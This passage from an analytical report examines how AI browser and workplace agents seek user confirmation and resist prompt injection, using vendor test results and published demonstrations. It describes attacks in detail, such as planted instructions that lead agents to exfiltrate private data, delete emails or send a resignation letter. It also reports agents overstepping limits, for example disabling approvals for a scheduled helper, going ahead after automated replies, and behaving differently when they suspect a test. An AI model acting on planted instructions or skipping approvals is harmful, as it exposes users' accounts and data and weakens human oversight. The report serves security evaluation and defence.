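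General recall, in the last column, barely changes apart from a dip for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI trained before it moved the policy into the instructions, scored the same as GPT-5.4, so the move neither improved nor reduced recall on this test. Models became much more capable between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6, but general recall stayed between 91% and 94%. Some of the remaining misses may be cases where reasonable people would disagree about whether the agent needed to ask, and a better model wouldn't fix those.

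The drop in the payments column, from 100% to 98% for Sol and Terra, would matter more if it is real. One payment in 50 would go through without the agent asking, in the category where users most expect to be asked. OpenAI didn't publish the number of tasks or a margin of error with these results, and the cheapest model, Luna, scored 100%, so the drop could easily be noise.

The series then stops. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, doesn't list a confirmation test, probably because the update was for ordinary chat and left ChatGPT Work and Codex on the July models. OpenAI also left the test out of the model safety chapter of its GPT-6 Astra card in September, when it already had a harder test.

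### Sol asks 98% of the time and still spends money without permission

The harder test used the workplace tasks mentioned earlier, which OpenAI set in realistic software for email, messaging, sales and project management. The tasks involved ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files or contacts, and complicated permissions, but all of them could be finished safely. OpenAI measured how often something happened that the user hadn't authorised, first without the written confirmation policy and then with it.

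| Unintended outcome | Sol without policy | Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

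Sol asked before 98% of financial transactions in the July test, but in September, with the same kind of policy in its instructions, it made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of cases. Both results can be right because the tasks differed. In an ordinary task, the agent reaches a payment page and the rule plainly applies. In the workplace tasks, the agent may believe that the user has already agreed, perhaps because an earlier message approved a similar invoice from a similar supplier, so it doesn't ask or asks about the wrong thing. OpenAI chose these tasks to provoke failures, so the rate in ordinary use should be far below 7.4%.

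The policy worked best where the action was easiest to recognise. It cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths and eliminated its destructive actions. Sol's misdirected data fell by only about two-fifths, and Astra's didn't improve. A payment usually comes with a button marked "Pay", but a disclosure can happen during an otherwise harmless step, such as pasting a summary into a shared document. The agent then has to realise that the summary contains something private and that people outside the company can read the document.

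OpenAI also ran a test much closer to ordinary work. It replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex, stopping each before the last turn, and had Astra complete that turn in a simulated environment. A monitoring model flagged 34 of the completions, or 0.063%, for behavior a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for Sol. This category includes deleting data from cloud storage without asking for approval.

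The individual cases are more worrying than the rate. In one, a user wanted an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks and merge the results when certain conditions were met. Without asking, Astra gave the helper every available action across its connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for each action, and scheduled it. In a recall test this would count as a single miss, although it removed approval requests from every later run.

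### Five consequential actions in one task

An agent with 92% recall can still miss a confirmation in a task that needs several. For example, to cancel a dinner, an agent might have to take five consequential actions by cancelling the restaurant booking, emailing three guests and deleting the calendar entry. If it has a 92% chance of asking before each action, and the misses are independent, the chance that it asks all five times is 0.92⁵, or 66%. That leaves about a one-in-three chance that it takes at least one action without asking.

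| Recall per action | 1 action | 5 actions | 10 actions | 20 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 8% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 94% | 6% | 27% | 46% | 71% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

The table gives the chance that the agent fails to ask about at least one action. The chance of harm is lower because most of these actions are what the user wanted. Harm occurs only if the agent also makes a mistake on the same action and a second safeguard misses it.

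The misses probably aren't independent. The three guests' emails are nearly the same action, so an agent that fails to ask about the first will probably fail to ask about the others. If all five misses always came together, the chance that the agent takes any action without asking would fall back to 8%, but in those cases it would take all five without asking. The expected number of unasked actions is 0.4 whether or not the misses are independent.

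If the user approves the first email, the agent may instead treat the other two as approved, which would make it less likely to ask about them than about the first. The type of task also matters. Scores for payments were 98% to 100%, so 92% would be too pessimistic for a task made up of payments.

OpenAI has some evidence on how dots, the always-on agents it launched in September 2026 on GPT-6 Astra, handle longer work. Testers gave a dot a chain of related tasks in one persistent workspace. What the dot was allowed to do often changed between tasks without notice, so it had to work out the limits from business records, earlier decisions and its confirmation policy. Some runs contained an action beyond the task's scope, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document. This happened in 8.6% of runs with chains of seven tasks and 19.7% of runs with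 chains of twelve.

If every task carried the same independent risk, the first figure would imply a rate of about 14% for the longer chain. The observed rate is higher, which would fit an agent that gradually loses track of which permissions still apply. OpenAI didn't state the number of runs, so the gap might also be chance. The result for twelve tasks improved when the testers gave the model an explicit reasoning budget. None of the violations was severe.

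The dots handled explicit changes much better. In a separate test of 49 episodes, someone withdrew a permission or changed the scope partway through a task. The dots responded correctly in 45, including all 17 where the permission itself changed. Telling an agent that an approval has expired seems to work much better than expecting it to infer this.

### Asking when there is no need

An agent could reach 100% recall by asking before every click. To judge a confirmation policy, a tester also needs to know what share of the agent's questions were necessary, which OpenAI's recall tables don't include. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 94% on general confirmations, but one could have interrupted users twice as often as the other.

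OpenAI does track needless questions, but in ChatGPT conversations. For the GPT-5.4 system card, it took a sample of recent anonymized conversations, had the new model generate a new final reply for each, and labelled the replies automatically. One label was "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations". OpenAI classes this as deception, alongside behaviours such as pretending to have used a tool, because its earlier research found it among the deceptive habits of GPT-5.1 Thinking. The likely reasoning is that a model can ask "shall I go ahead?" to put off work it was already told to do.

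A browser agent may be sincere and still ask its user for confirmation too often. OpenAI used the ChatGPT check mainly to catch large regressions before release, and it found none. A rate measured in chat wouldn't apply to shopping or email, because most chat replies have no outside effect to confirm.

Operator's refusals give an idea of how overcautious an agent can be. OpenAI tuned them to be especially careful for the first release. It released Operator knowing that, on a standard set of questions, the agent avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. The card gives no equivalent number for needless confirmations, so it isn't clear whether Operator, with its 92% recall, also asked for confirmation too often.

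OpenAI's best published design for measuring both errors is its test of Auto-review, a second model that answers some approval requests in the user's place. For dots, OpenAI took records of its employees' sessions and edited them so that an action became forbidden, for instance by deleting the sentence in which the user had allowed it. It made 30 such cases in each of six categories, including data disclosure, destructive actions and financial commitments, and measured how many the reviewer rejected. It then replayed 5,000 unedited requests to measure how many the reviewer rejected during normal work.

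The reviewer did well overall but slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had given permission. The agents also struggled with these cases in the workplace tasks, so the reviewer is weakest where they most need one. The same two measurements would work for confirmation prompts. Testers could remove the user's permission from some sessions to see whether the agent notices, and leave other sessions unchanged to count the interruptions.

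### Tests by outsiders

The recall figures all come from OpenAI's tests of its own models. Other vendors' documents contain no comparable figures. Anthropic's launch tests of its Chrome extension skipped most confirmations, Google promises only that Chrome's agent will try to pause, and the AI Agent Index found no internal safety results from Perplexity. Customers can therefore compare the products' written rules but not how reliably the agents follow them.

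OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra card that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Attacking systems outside the exercise would have been out of bounds. Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those runs, Astra identified the messages as automated in its reasoning.

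A test that checked only whether the agent asked would have counted those runs as successes. A browser agent would make an equivalent mistake if it asked "shall I send this?" and then did so after getting an automatic "your message has been received" from another part of the system. Confirmation works only if the agent waits for the user's answer and doesn't treat any other message as that answer.

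The result may not transfer to shopping or email, because the exercise was hard, earlier attempts had failed, and the setup encouraged persistence. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. Clear instructions sharply reduced how often Astra went out of bounds, from 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet to 2 of 500 when they prohibited using it.

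A growing problem for all of these measurements is that an agent may ask more carefully when it suspects a test. In the replayed Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed such suspicion in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI left those cases out, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so suspicion stated in the reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated suspicion might.

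OpenAI's newest models, released in November 2026, performed about as well as Astra on most alignment tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was in a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the new models' system card, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks equal scores now mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. This argument applies only partly to confirmation tests, since a model has little reason to hide a tendency to send emails without asking, and many missed confirmations look like ordinary misjudgments.

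### Average recall and a deliberate attacker

Most of these tests do not include an attacker who tries to stop the agent from asking. In the recall tests, the agent gets an ordinary task and has to notice that a rule applies. The workplace tasks are deliberately confusing, but the confusion comes from the instructions and the software.

If a model asks for confirmation in 94% of situations, an attacker can look for one of the other 6% and build a page around it. A planted instruction can also mislead the agent about what the user has approved. The near-perfect scores on payments are therefore reassuring about ordinary mistakes, such as ordering the wrong shoes, but they are much weaker evidence that an agent is safe on a malicious page.

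Before launching dots, OpenAI had testers try to get around the confirmation questions. The testers posed as coworkers and automated services, and used a range of user requests, some very permissive. They found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and how they sought confirmation. OpenAI rewrote the confirmation policy and retested selected scenarios. The new wording fixed the problems in those scenarios, even when the user had told the dot never to ask permission. Some vulnerabilities remained at launch. OpenAI judged them acceptable because the attacks were often hard to repeat and usually needed a lot of preparation, along with either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

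## Laboratory tests of prompt injection

Recall tests measure how often an agent asks for confirmation, but not how many attacks reach that point. A confirmation prompt is needed only when the model follows a planted instruction and the product's filters miss it. OpenAI and Anthropic measure this with an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that get the agent to do what the attacker wants. Some of their tests cover the model alone, and others include the filters that customers get. For one Claude model, the two results differ by a factor of about 400.

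### Operator and its monitor

OpenAI tested Operator's model, without the monitor or watch mode, on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had worked on older versions at some point and had outcomes that software could check. The model fell for 62% of them with no mitigations and 47% with written instructions alone. The final model fell for 23%, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI then reviewed the examples by hand and found only one truly concerning case, which the monitor caught.

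The 23% success rate is hard to interpret. OpenAI chose scenarios that had already worked, so randomly chosen attacks would probably succeed less often. But the company also knew about these scenarios while strengthening the model, so the final rate may be lower than it would be for unfamiliar attacks.

It's also unclear whether asking the user counted as a successful defence. In OpenAI's example of a mitigated injection, Operator asked the user about the survey email. If the 31 scenarios were scored the same way, some of the attacks counted as failures would have succeeded with a user who said yes.

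The monitor did much better than the model. It caught 99% of 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions, in which testers play the attacker, and missed only one borderline case that Operator didn't fall for anyway. But OpenAI measured this after updating the monitor. Recall before the update was 79%, because testers in one session had found new attacks. The lower figure is probably a better estimate of the share of a new attacker's attempts the monitor would catch on the first day.

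If the model and the monitor failed independently, an attack that fools the model 23% of the time and escapes the monitor 1% of the time would succeed about once in 430 attempts. If the monitor instead caught 79% of attacks, that rate would rise to about once in 21. A detected attack can still succeed if the user tells Operator to continue.

### How often the monitor is wrong

The monitor's 46 false alarms in 13,704 ordinary screens come to one in about 298. For a task that takes 50 screens, the chance of at least one needless pause is:

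1 − (1 − 46/13,704)⁵⁰ ≈ 15%

The chance of at least one false alarm in a 100-screen task is about 29%. Both figures assume that false alarms are independent, which they probably aren't. A news article about prompt injection, for example, might set off the monitor on every screen as the agent scrolls through it. The average would still be about one false alarm per six 50-screen tasks, but the false alarms would be concentrated in fewer tasks, with several pauses in each.

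OpenAI also reported 90% precision, meaning nine in ten alarms were correct, but it measured this on a dataset full of attacks. Attacks should be much rarer in ordinary use. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the monitor would raise about one correct alarm and 34 false ones for every 10,000 screens. A user who had seen several of these warnings would have good reason to think the next one was wrong too.

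### ChatGPT agent and stolen data

OpenAI published the share of attacks that ChatGPT agent resisted, separated by type of attack. The table instead gives the share that succeeded. These are again tests of the model alone.

| Type of attack | Operator, original model | Operator, o3 model | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser, synthetic examples | Not reported | Not reported | 0.5% |
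| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch, visual browser | 42% | 25% | 33% |

ChatGPT agent was better than the o3 version of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions but worse at protecting data. OpenAI didn't publish the number of cases, so the two-point difference for data already in the conversation could easily be noise. The eight-point difference for data the agent had to fetch is more likely to be real.

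A theft rate of one in three is bad, even for attacks that OpenAI took from red-teaming because they were difficult. Data theft is also hard to stop with a confirmation prompt, since the agent may not recognise that it is disclosing data. OpenAI had other defences, including monitors, watch mode and the limits on memory and the terminal described earlier, but it didn't publish an attack success rate for the whole product.

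The 0.5% in the first row shows how much the choice of attacks matters. OpenAI generated those examples synthetically, whereas the attacks in the other rows came from people trying to break the agent.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

By 2026 OpenAI was using GPT-Red, an automated attacker it trained by rewarding prompts that made other models break their rules. In August the company added GPT-Red results to the GPT-5.6 system card. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks hidden in outside content, the main concern for browser agents, succeeded 3.77% of the time against the flagship model, Sol, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which are cheaper. Attacks typed directly by the user succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time.

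TechRepublic notes that these percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. That probability depends on how often an agent encounters attacks, how good the attacks are, and what other defenses are in place.

In September OpenAI reported that 0.21% of the indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, down from 3.77% against Sol. Astra's training included attacks from an automated red-teamer of the same kind as GPT-Red, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with GPT-Red's style.

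OpenAI also ran a test in which an agent on a browsing task could reach a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Sol followed them 52% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is not a typical rate. Still, Sol can score 3.77% or 52%, depending on the test. Astra did well on both tests, which is encouraging.

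### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic has published more figures on browser use. In each row of the table, the first percentage is for the model alone and the second is for the model with the product's automatic safeguards. None of the tests has a user approving or rejecting actions.

| Test | Model | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | Preview of Claude for Chrome | 23.6% | 11.2% |
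| November 2025, attacker that combines techniques | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026, 129 scenarios | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026, 129 scenarios | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| September 2026, 110 scenarios | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

Anthropic changed the attacks between tests, so comparisons within a row are much more reliable than comparisons between rows. Opus 4.8 faced a different test from Opus 4.5, with attacks written by professional red-teamers, so the fourfold difference in their results does not show that Opus 4.8 is four times as easy to fool.

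In the August 2025 test, which covered 29 attack scenarios in autonomous mode, Anthropic's safeguards cut the attack success rate by about half. In November Anthropic tested the original safeguards against a new attacker that combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts at each environment. They reduced the success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6% for Opus 4.5, and from 13.8% to 10.7% for the older Sonnet 4. The original safeguards had therefore worked much better on the original test cases than against a stronger attacker, although Anthropic may have counted slightly different things as safeguards in the two tests. Improved safeguards brought the rate for Opus 4.5 down to 1.4%.

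Anthropic's current safety guide lists an attack success rate of less than 0.08% for Opus 4.8, which comes from the July test. Anthropic ran ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios inside Claude Cowork, arranged so that the agent always saw the attack, and used software to check whether each attempt had worked. One of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. This is a very good result, but one success is too few to distinguish a rate of 0.08% from, say, 0.3%.

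Zero successful attacks also leave some doubt. If 2.7% of scenarios of this kind were breakable, Anthropic would still see no failures about one time in twenty if it tested 110 new ones. The ten attempts per scenario don't reduce this uncertainty much, because they repeat the same situation.

Anthropic's Fable models have extra filters for cybersecurity and biology that can hand a request to an older model. In the September test, Anthropic found that 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came after such a handover, 20 of them against Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 took over in only 11% of attempts, so attacks on it succeeded about one time in six, compared with less than 1% of the time when Fable 5.1 handled the whole attempt. The filters therefore made prompt injection more likely to succeed by passing some requests to a more vulnerable model.

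Automatic screening stopped all 29, and Anthropic checked by hand that the successful attacks were in low-severity scenarios. Anthropic has since upgraded the model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the September rates apply to the previous version.

### Attacks that reach the user's approval

The near-zero rates apply to Anthropic's automatic mode, with both the probes and the classifier running. An attack that succeeds in this mode has got past the classifier, so in most cases Claude would not have asked for confirmation. The confirmation prompt therefore gives no further protection against these attacks, except where a fixed rule still requires it, such as before Claude enters sensitive data.

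In manual mode, the user approves actions instead of the classifier. The probes still run, but Anthropic's 2026 browser results don't include a figure for the probes alone. Two other results allow a rough estimate. In November 2025, better scanning and better handling of what it found cut successful browser attacks on Opus 4.5 by about four-fifths. On the desktop in July 2026, the probes cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 much less, from 7.14% to 5.11%. If those proportions held for Opus 4.8 in the browser, between about 6% and 23% of the test attacks would reach the user for approval. For Fable 5.1, the same calculation gives roughly 0.5% to 2%.

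These are guesses, but if they are right, someone who switched to manual mode with an older model, hoping to be safer, could have been relying on their own attention far more than they would expect from the 0.08% figure. With "Allow all for this website" or Skip mode, many of the same attacks would go through.

### Known attacks and new attackers

A company that knows about an attack can train its model to resist it and its filters to recognise it. A test that reuses the attack then partly measures how well the company has fixed old problems. A real attacker can study the current defences and try something else.

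Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and its September results include an example. In the test, Shade, an automated attacker made by the security firm Gray Swan, gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The existing version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93%. With the probes on, the existing version succeeded in 0.39% of attempts and the stronger one in 18.21%.

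The older attacker had a 2.68% success rate against Opus 5, and the stronger one reached 91% against the same model. Anthropic says the stronger attacker had unrealistic advantages because Gray Swan trained it on the scenarios used in the test, and that the tasks were coding, not browsing. Both points are fair, but the older attacker had also trained on those scenarios, so that training can't explain the difference between the two results. The 2.68% result was a poor guide to how a better attacker would do.

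OpenAI found a similar gap between human and automated attackers. It reported that on an internal copy of a public prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Human testing had therefore understated the model's vulnerability. OpenAI has used GPT-Red to strengthen later models, but others can also build automated attackers.

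Repeated attempts also make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a desktop-style interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had broken through 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A published success rate means little without the number of attempts, because a low rate per attempt can still add up to a high chance of an eventual breach.

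### Gray Swan's benchmark

Most of the figures so far come from companies testing their own products. Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark is closer to an independent comparison. The firm built it with several model developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark uses attacks that people submitted to Gray Swan's public contests and that worked on several models. The scenarios involve stolen or destroyed data, compromised systems and unintended payments.

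In September 2026 the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was:

- 1.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1
- 4.8% for Anthropic's Opus 5
- 8.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra
- 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash
- 27.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol

Anthropic and OpenAI each published results for their own models on nearly the same set of about 1,800 attacks. Astra ran with its safeguards on, whereas the Claude models ran without the defences specific to prompt injection, which makes Anthropic's lead more impressive. However, Anthropic leaves out models that contestants had attacked directly, including some of its own older ones. Such models score worse because many of the attacks were made for them.

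The benchmark also became harder during the year. In July, Opus 5 scored 2.0% and Sol 20.0% on an earlier set of 1,130 attacks. Two months later, with newer attacks added, both models scored worse. Test conditions also changed a little, but worse scores would be expected if a model's score partly depends on how old the attacks are.

The benchmark covers coding, tool use and computer use, but has no separate category for browsing. Computer use, the closest category to what a browser agent does, was Fable 5.1's weakest area, with an attack success rate of 4.1% after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. The overall rate of 1.0% is therefore probably too low for an agent that clicks through websites. Gray Swan also tests models with varying safeguards, rather than finished browsers with their site permissions and prompts. Outside tests of those products are mostly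 single demonstrations, which can show that an attack works but not how often.

### The dispute over a low rate

When Anthropic announced the fall from 23.6% to 11.2%, Willison called the lower figure "a catastrophic failure rate". He had trouble imagining how it could be a good idea to release such a product without completely reliable protection. Anthropic presented the same figure as progress. The product's default settings also included site permissions and confirmations.

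Anthropic said that even Opus 4.5's rate of about 1% was a "meaningful risk", and it warns users in its safety guide that new attacks may emerge that its evaluations did not cover. Press coverage has sometimes been more optimistic. The Decoder reported the zero result in the July test under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though the article adds that the result holds only with automatic mode on and cites OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved.

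The vendors' best argument is that their tests favour the attacker more than the web does. In the adaptive tests, the attacker practises on the same scenarios used for scoring and gets up to 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know which agent will read the page or what the user has asked for, and may be noticed after many failed attempts. In the browser tests, the agent also encounters an attack in every attempt, whereas most ordinary pages contain none. An 11.2% success rate therefore doesn't mean that 11.2% of tasks would go wrong.

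Willison's side can fairly reply that attackers don't need a high success rate. Anthropic itself points out that someone can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If a thousand agents read it, an 11.2% rate would mean about 112 victims, 1.4% would mean 14, and 0.08% about one. But the thousand agents run the same model and read the same message, so a given email will probably work on many of them or on almost none. The attacker can also test it on their own copy of the product before sending it.

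Willison was right that an 11.2% attack success rate is far too high when attackers can choose where to strike and a user's inbox can contain enough to take over their other accounts. His demand for 100% reliability is harder to defend now that the best published rates are hundreds of times lower. People accept some risk from phishing emails, and an agent that is fooled less often than its owner could reasonably be trusted with some of the same work.

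The low rates come from the vendors' own attacks, and the change from 2.68% to 91% shows how quickly a better attacker can make such a rate obsolete. This hardly matters for a task like comparing hotel prices while logged out, but it would be unwise to assume a rate of 0.08% for an agent with access to a mailbox.

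## Published demonstrations against products on sale

In published demonstrations, testers give an agent an ordinary task, attack it along the way and describe what it did. Unlike an attack success rate, these accounts sometimes show what the user asked for and whether the agent stopped to check with the user. Outsiders ran two of the five best-documented demonstrations, a firm hired by the vendor ran one, and vendors ran the other two on their own agents.

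### Operator and the data it only typed

Johann Rehberger, who had extracted Operator's system prompt, paid $200 for a month of ChatGPT Pro to test how well the agent resisted prompt injection. He published the results in February 2025 in *ChatGPT Operator*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

He asked Operator to look into a GitHub issue in which he had planted instructions. Strangers can post issues on most GitHub projects. Operator followed the instructions to another site where he was logged in, copied private contact details from his account, including email and home addresses and a phone number, and typed them into a page he controlled. He tried this with accounts on several well-known sites, and it worked on all of them.

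Operator's last-step rule should have covered giving someone's home address to a stranger. But Rehberger's page only needed Operator to type text, and Operator rarely asked for confirmation before doing that. When he tried to make it press an "Update" button, it generally stopped to ask. The exception was his first attempt to change his GitHub status, which went through without a confirmation request and which he couldn't reproduce.

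He recorded three kinds of interruption. On GitHub and Outlook, Operator asked him to watch what it was doing. In the chat, it asked whether to go ahead with a particular action. When it moved between sites during a complicated task, a separate dialogue sometimes stopped it and offered to pause or resume. That dialogue could take 20 seconds or more to appear, so he suspected that another process was deciding whether to show it.

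The question in the chat gave the user something specific to judge, but the separate dialogue was much less consistent. The best example he saw explained what was about to happen and why the warning had appeared. Mostly he got a generic notice that websites might contain conflicting instructions. It didn't identify the site or show the text, so someone halfway through a task would have almost nothing to base a decision on.

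His tests also set off OpenAI's injection monitor. When he waited a few days, refined the attack and tried again, it often worked at first. OpenAI could update the monitor quickly once it knew of an attack, but a real attacker wouldn't tell the company.

Rehberger sent OpenAI the details and videos about three weeks before he published. The attacks kept working fairly reliably for roughly two more weeks and then stopped, and he didn't know what OpenAI had changed. OpenAI has since closed Operator. Its later rules on typing personal data address the gap he used.

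### Claude and the deleted emails

When Anthropic announced the preview of Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it described a test that Claude had failed. The user asked Claude to go through an inbox. One message, posing as a request from the user's employer, asked for emails to be deleted as a security measure and said no confirmation was needed. Claude selected the user's emails and deleted them without asking.

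A confirmation prompt should catch this, since deletion is hard to undo and the user had not requested the deletion. Whether this version of Claude was supposed to ask is less clear, because Anthropic's published examples of high-risk actions didn't include deletion and the tests ran in autonomous mode. Claude could have skipped the question because of the mode or because it believed what it read. It said the security team had requested the deletions, which suggests belief, but it might still have asked in the ordinary mode.

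The test took place before Claude had the defences that customers got. With those defences, Claude recognised the email as probable phishing and did nothing. Anthropic had improved Claude's judgment of the email, but the user still wouldn't be asked about the deletion. Ignoring an email this suspicious is better than asking, because the user has no reason to consider the request. If the email were believable, such as one from a real manager about clearing out old project files, the agent would do better to ask.

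Anthropic also gave Claude more detailed instructions on sensitive data and actions, and began testing classifiers that look for unusual requests for data.

In August 2026 Anthropic retired the set of attacks it had developed for the pilot, because none of them still worked on Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the extra filters. The set presumably included the deletion email. Under its current rule, Claude needs the user's permission to delete emails, but this would stop the attack only if Claude didn't mistake the email's sender for the user.

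### Comet and the page summary

In July 2025, researchers at Brave found a serious flaw in Perplexity's Comet while comparing existing browser agents with the one they were planning. In their demonstration, a user asked Comet only to summarize a discussion thread, but one comment contained planted instructions. Following these instructions, Comet found the user's email address, opened their webmail, read a one-time login code and gave the address and code to the attacker, who could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

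A confirmation prompt could have let the user stop the attack when Comet opened the mailbox or when it was about to disclose the code, but Comet showed no prompt at either point. The attack needed nothing from the user beyond the request for a summary. That request makes the failure worse, because someone who asks for a summary expects the browser to read a page and has no reason to watch for other actions.

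The first repair took two days, but the dispute about whether it worked lasted much longer:

- On 25 July, Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity.
- On 27 July, Perplexity acknowledged it and released a fix.
- On 28 July, Brave tested again and found the fix incomplete.
- On 11 August, Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish.
- On 13 August, Brave's final test suggested that Perplexity had closed the hole.
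- On 20 August, Brave published its report. It later added that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, and that it had reported the problem again.

Perplexity's head of communications told the press that "this vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked directly with Brave to repair it, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Both companies could be right, since Perplexity was referring to the reported flaw and Brave to similar attacks. Perplexity didn't publish a list of what it had changed, so users couldn't tell how much the fix covered.

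On 1 October Brave reported another weakness to Perplexity, in how Comet handled screenshots. Brave published it on 21 October in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025), along with a flaw in Fellou, a smaller AI browser. Willison (2025) noted that Brave's post did not make clear whether either company had fixed its bug.

That November, Perplexity announced controls that include a pause before Comet opens personal accounts, which should cover the mailbox in Brave's first demonstration. According to Notebookcheck, the security company Zenity has since misdirected Comet, in March 2026 and again that August.

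### Comet before its launch

Perplexity had already seen something very similar. In April 2025, before releasing Comet, it hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack the browser's assistant. Trail of Bits published an account of the work in February 2026.

Here too, the user only asked for a summary of a web page, which the auditors controlled. Every attack they developed sent the contents of the user's Gmail account to their server. The relevant confirmation would again come before private messages leave the mailbox, and the firm doesn't mention any such prompt.

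In one attack, the auditors planted text that posed as a message from the user giving Comet permission to share personal data, and Comet acted on it. A rule requiring the assistant to ask before sharing personal data might not have helped, because the planted text made it look as if the user had already agreed.

Perplexity says it closed these gaps before launch, which may well be true of the particular attacks. But in July, the month of Comet's first limited release, Brave achieved a similar result with an attack that also began with a page summary and reached the user's Gmail. Perplexity has since published its own research on detecting planted instructions.

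The auditors' five recommendations to companies are to work out in advance how an attacker could use each tool, keep the user's words apart from outside content, test with real attacks, check what goes into the model, and withhold abilities the agent doesn't need. None is to ask the user more often. An agent that can't open a mailbox, for example, doesn't have to decide whether to ask before opening it. Withholding abilities is good advice for a page summariser but harder to follow for a product marketed as able to do anything in the browser.

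### Atlas and the resignation letter

In December 2025, OpenAI demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT Atlas that came from an automated attacker it had trained to find prompt injections. The user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this task, the agent read a malicious email in the inbox and followed its instructions, sending the user's chief executive a resignation letter and never writing the reply.

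Atlas's agent was supposed to ask before sending an email, but OpenAI didn't say whether a confirmation prompt appeared before the resignation letter went out. Either the agent didn't ask or the test setup approved the message automatically. It seems more likely that the agent didn't ask, because OpenAI writes that it treated the planted instruction to resign as authoritative, and it may also have taken that instruction as permission to send the letter.

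It is unfortunate that OpenAI left this out, because the confirmation prompt would have been unusually easy to answer. Hardly anyone who wanted an out-of-office message would approve a resignation, however quickly they read the prompt. The attack succeeds only if the user never sees the prompt or if it describes the email too vaguely.

Before settling on an attack, the automated attacker could test drafts on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's private reasoning after each attempt, advantages that outsiders lack. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports, and it could lead the agent through harmful tasks that took dozens of steps or more.

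OpenAI says these discoveries prompted that month's security update for Atlas. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, doubted that this would be enough. He told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that such testing can catch obvious failures but the underlying problem remains until there are clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they follow.

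In August 2026, the month OpenAI closed Atlas, Zenity showed at the Black Hat security conference that an attacker could get Atlas to prepare an Amazon purchase for delivery to the attacker's address. According to Calcalist, Atlas used another AI assistant to complete the transaction. This exposes a gap in any rule requiring an agent to ask before it buys something, because the agent may not treat an order placed by another assistant as its own purchase.

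### Reports from 2026

In 2026, researchers reported flaws in Claude's Chrome extension that let other software start certain tasks in place of the user. In the default mode at that time, the user still had to click an approval box, but in the hands-off mode the task ran without approval.

In May, after an earlier report, Anthropic limited which tasks outside software could start. The firm Manifold Security reported two issues on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It considered one to be part of the earlier problem, which it said was not yet fully fixed, and did not regard the other as a flaw that needed fixing. According to The Hacker News, there was still no patch on 14 July.

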